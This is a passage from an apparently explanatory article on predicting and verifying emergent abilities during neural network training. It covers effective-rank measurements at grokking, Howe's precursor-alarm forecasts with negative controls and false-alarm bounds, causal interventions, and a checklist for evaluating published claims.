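A signal can coincide with an event and still have a misleading value at that moment. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per input token, in small networks that grok modular arithmetic. Studies sometimes measure such a value when test accuracy rises and treat it as the complexity of the general solution.

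In Truong's main experiment, training held the total size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size at which an unconstrained network grokked. In the settings that grokked fastest, the effective rank was about 50 at grokking and about 7 after 200,000 steps. Over all the settings that compressed, the early reading was three to five times too high. It could also hide a real difference:

| Weight size, as a multiple of the reference | Rank at grokking | Rank after long training |
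|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |

The rank took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as grokking had taken. The delay depends on how close the rank must be to its final value to count as settled, but it was at least 10,000 steps.

Transformers trained to convergence showed a smaller error, with early readings 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. In a separate comparison with few seeds, adding only layer normalization, which rescales hidden states, reduced the share of compression completed by the time of grokking from 87% to 25%. A difference between two architectures at an event such as grokking may therefore be a difference in timing.

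Long training isn't a complete safeguard. In some networks, the rank stayed at about 22 after grokking and fell to about 4 much later, so Truong recommends checking that the final value has stopped changing. The paper also withdraws one of its earlier findings. With only four or five weight sizes, the time of compression seemed to follow the weight size, with a correlation of 0.95 for addition, but with nine sizes the correlation was 0.29.

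Comparing two tasks by their RankMe at the step when the model learns each one compares two different stages of training. Reporting the whole RankMe curve avoids this problem. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint about networks far simpler than a language model, but the problem is probably at least as serious in pretraining, where the learning rate keeps falling and RankMe can rise and fall more than once.

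### Howe's forecasts and runs that cannot learn

Howe has made the most complete attempt so far to score a precursor as a forecast. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, with the same settings but different seeds, on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before and some sequences repeat. As in his OLMo test, a previous-token score of 0.10 triggered the alarm and a copy advantage of 2 nats marked the event, but here the copy advantage had to meet its threshold at two consecutive measurements.

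All 30 runs learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before this, about 15% of the training steps up to that point, and runs with earlier alarms also learned to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. A forecast therefore needs separate scores for how well it ranks the runs and how far ahead it warns.

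Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 runs, then predicted an interval 300 steps wide for each of the other 15. All 15 intervals contained the event. Someone who knew only the settings would have to allow for the full range of 1,750 steps.

To measure false alarms, he also trained 15 negative controls, runs in which the ability cannot form. Ten used a language with no repeated sequences, and five used a model with only one layer, too few for an induction circuit. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Most studies of checkpoints have no such controls.

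He then designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous token helps even when nothing repeats. The simple alarm went off in all ten runs where copying could not form. An alarm that required both a previous-token head and some early copying behaviour at the same measurement never went off in those runs.

| Test | Alarm | Runs that learned to copy | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
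| Original settings | Previous-token head | Median lead 975 steps in 30 runs | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, fewer repeats | Previous-token head | Event inside the predicted interval in 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different language | Previous-token head | Event inside the predicted interval in 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Trap language | Previous-token head | – | 10 of 10 |
| Trap language | Head and early copying together | Median lead 1,900 steps in 10 runs | 0 of 10 |

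Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead, so a fixed offset of 975 steps no longer predicted when the event would occur. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm's step was about 84% of the event's step. He replaced the offset with a rule that the event falls between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm's step, and the rule held in all five runs at a new learning rate.

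The new rule adapts to other settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval of 1,375 steps, nearly as wide as the range of event times in the original 30 runs. The rule's limits also match the extremes of the 80 earlier runs almost exactly, so five successes are a weak test of it.

In total, the appropriate alarm had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If none of $n$ independent runs gives a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

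$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is about 9% for 33 runs. For the ten in the trap language, the only ones where the simple alarm failed, the bound is 26%. Bringing it below 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm, and below 1% would take 299. These bounds apply only to runs like the ones tested.

Howe's work is a single-author preprint about one ability in very small models, and other researchers had already identified that ability's precursor. He fixed the rules for the later tests before running them and reports the predictions that failed. This makes the results more credible, though independent replication would add more credibility. He doesn't claim that the method would work on frontier models, whose developers usually have one training run, no blocked copies of it, and no known precursor for the abilities that worry them.

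Two promising alarms failed in his earlier tests on 466 grokking runs. The first used the spectrum of the network's representations, needed no labels, and seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. On new runs it gave false alarms, and it turned out to detect mostly the experimental changes to training. The second combined several measures and gave a 10,400-step lead in ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero when the experimental changes altered the usual relation between weight size and generalization.

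### From timing to cause

A precursor can help predict an event without causing it. If the learning rate causes both, the precursor may forecast the event well until someone changes the learning-rate schedule. Showing that the precursor causes the event requires an intervention, and it matters whether the intervention is made on a saved checkpoint or during training.

Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a prompt and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Patching the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the earlier model lacked those patterns but could already use them. It doesn't explain why the patterns formed when they did. A useful control would be to insert patterns from a later checkpoint into 16 randomly chosen heads, because the original 16 were selected for their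 effect on the same prompt.

Their synthetic task comes closer to testing what causes learning. Like Gopalani and Hu, they strengthened attention to the correct positions throughout training. The long plateaus in the loss disappeared, and the model learned almost immediately. Howe made a similar kind of intervention by removing the repeated sequences from the training data, which prevented both the previous-token head and the ability from developing.

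Neither experiment changed a geometric measure such as RankMe or the LLC. To test whether such a measure matters, a researcher could train several copies of a model from the same early checkpoint on the same text, with a penalty that prevents the usual collapse in RankMe. If the copies then learn the ability later than usual, the collapse may matter for learning it. A second set of copies should get an equally strong penalty on something unrelated, since almost any added constraint can slow learning.

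The reverse experiment, making the relevant examples rarer, is also worth running and should delay the ability. If the signal still appears at its old step, it was probably tracking something else. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that interventions may be necessary to link circuits to the early state changes in PolyPythias, because those changes come at very similar steps in every seed, leaving little variation to correlate.

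### A checklist for published claims

1. Find out how many training runs support the claim. Thousands of checkpoints from one run are still one run.

2. Look for the correlation after removing the trend and controlling for the learning rate. Then look for a mismatched comparison, such as the signal for one task against the learning curve of another.

3. Count the layers, components, thresholds and time windows that the researchers could have chosen from, and see whether they corrected for them or tested their choice on new runs.

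4. Check that the event has a fixed criterion, that the ability lasts, and that the date doesn't depend on a single prompt.

5. See whether the value at the event has settled, or whether the paper shows the curve well beyond it.

6. For a claimed precursor, ask for the lead as well as the ranking, and compare both with a simple rule based on the loss and with a constant date.

7. Look for runs in which the ability cannot form, including some where the precursor is useful for another reason. Work out the upper bound on the false-alarm rate from their number.

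8. Check whether the researchers fixed the rule before seeing the test runs, and whether it still worked after a change in learning rate, batch size or data.

9. If the claim is causal, find the intervention and its control. Patching a checkpoint supports a claim about how the model works at that step, and a claim about what made the ability form needs a change during training.
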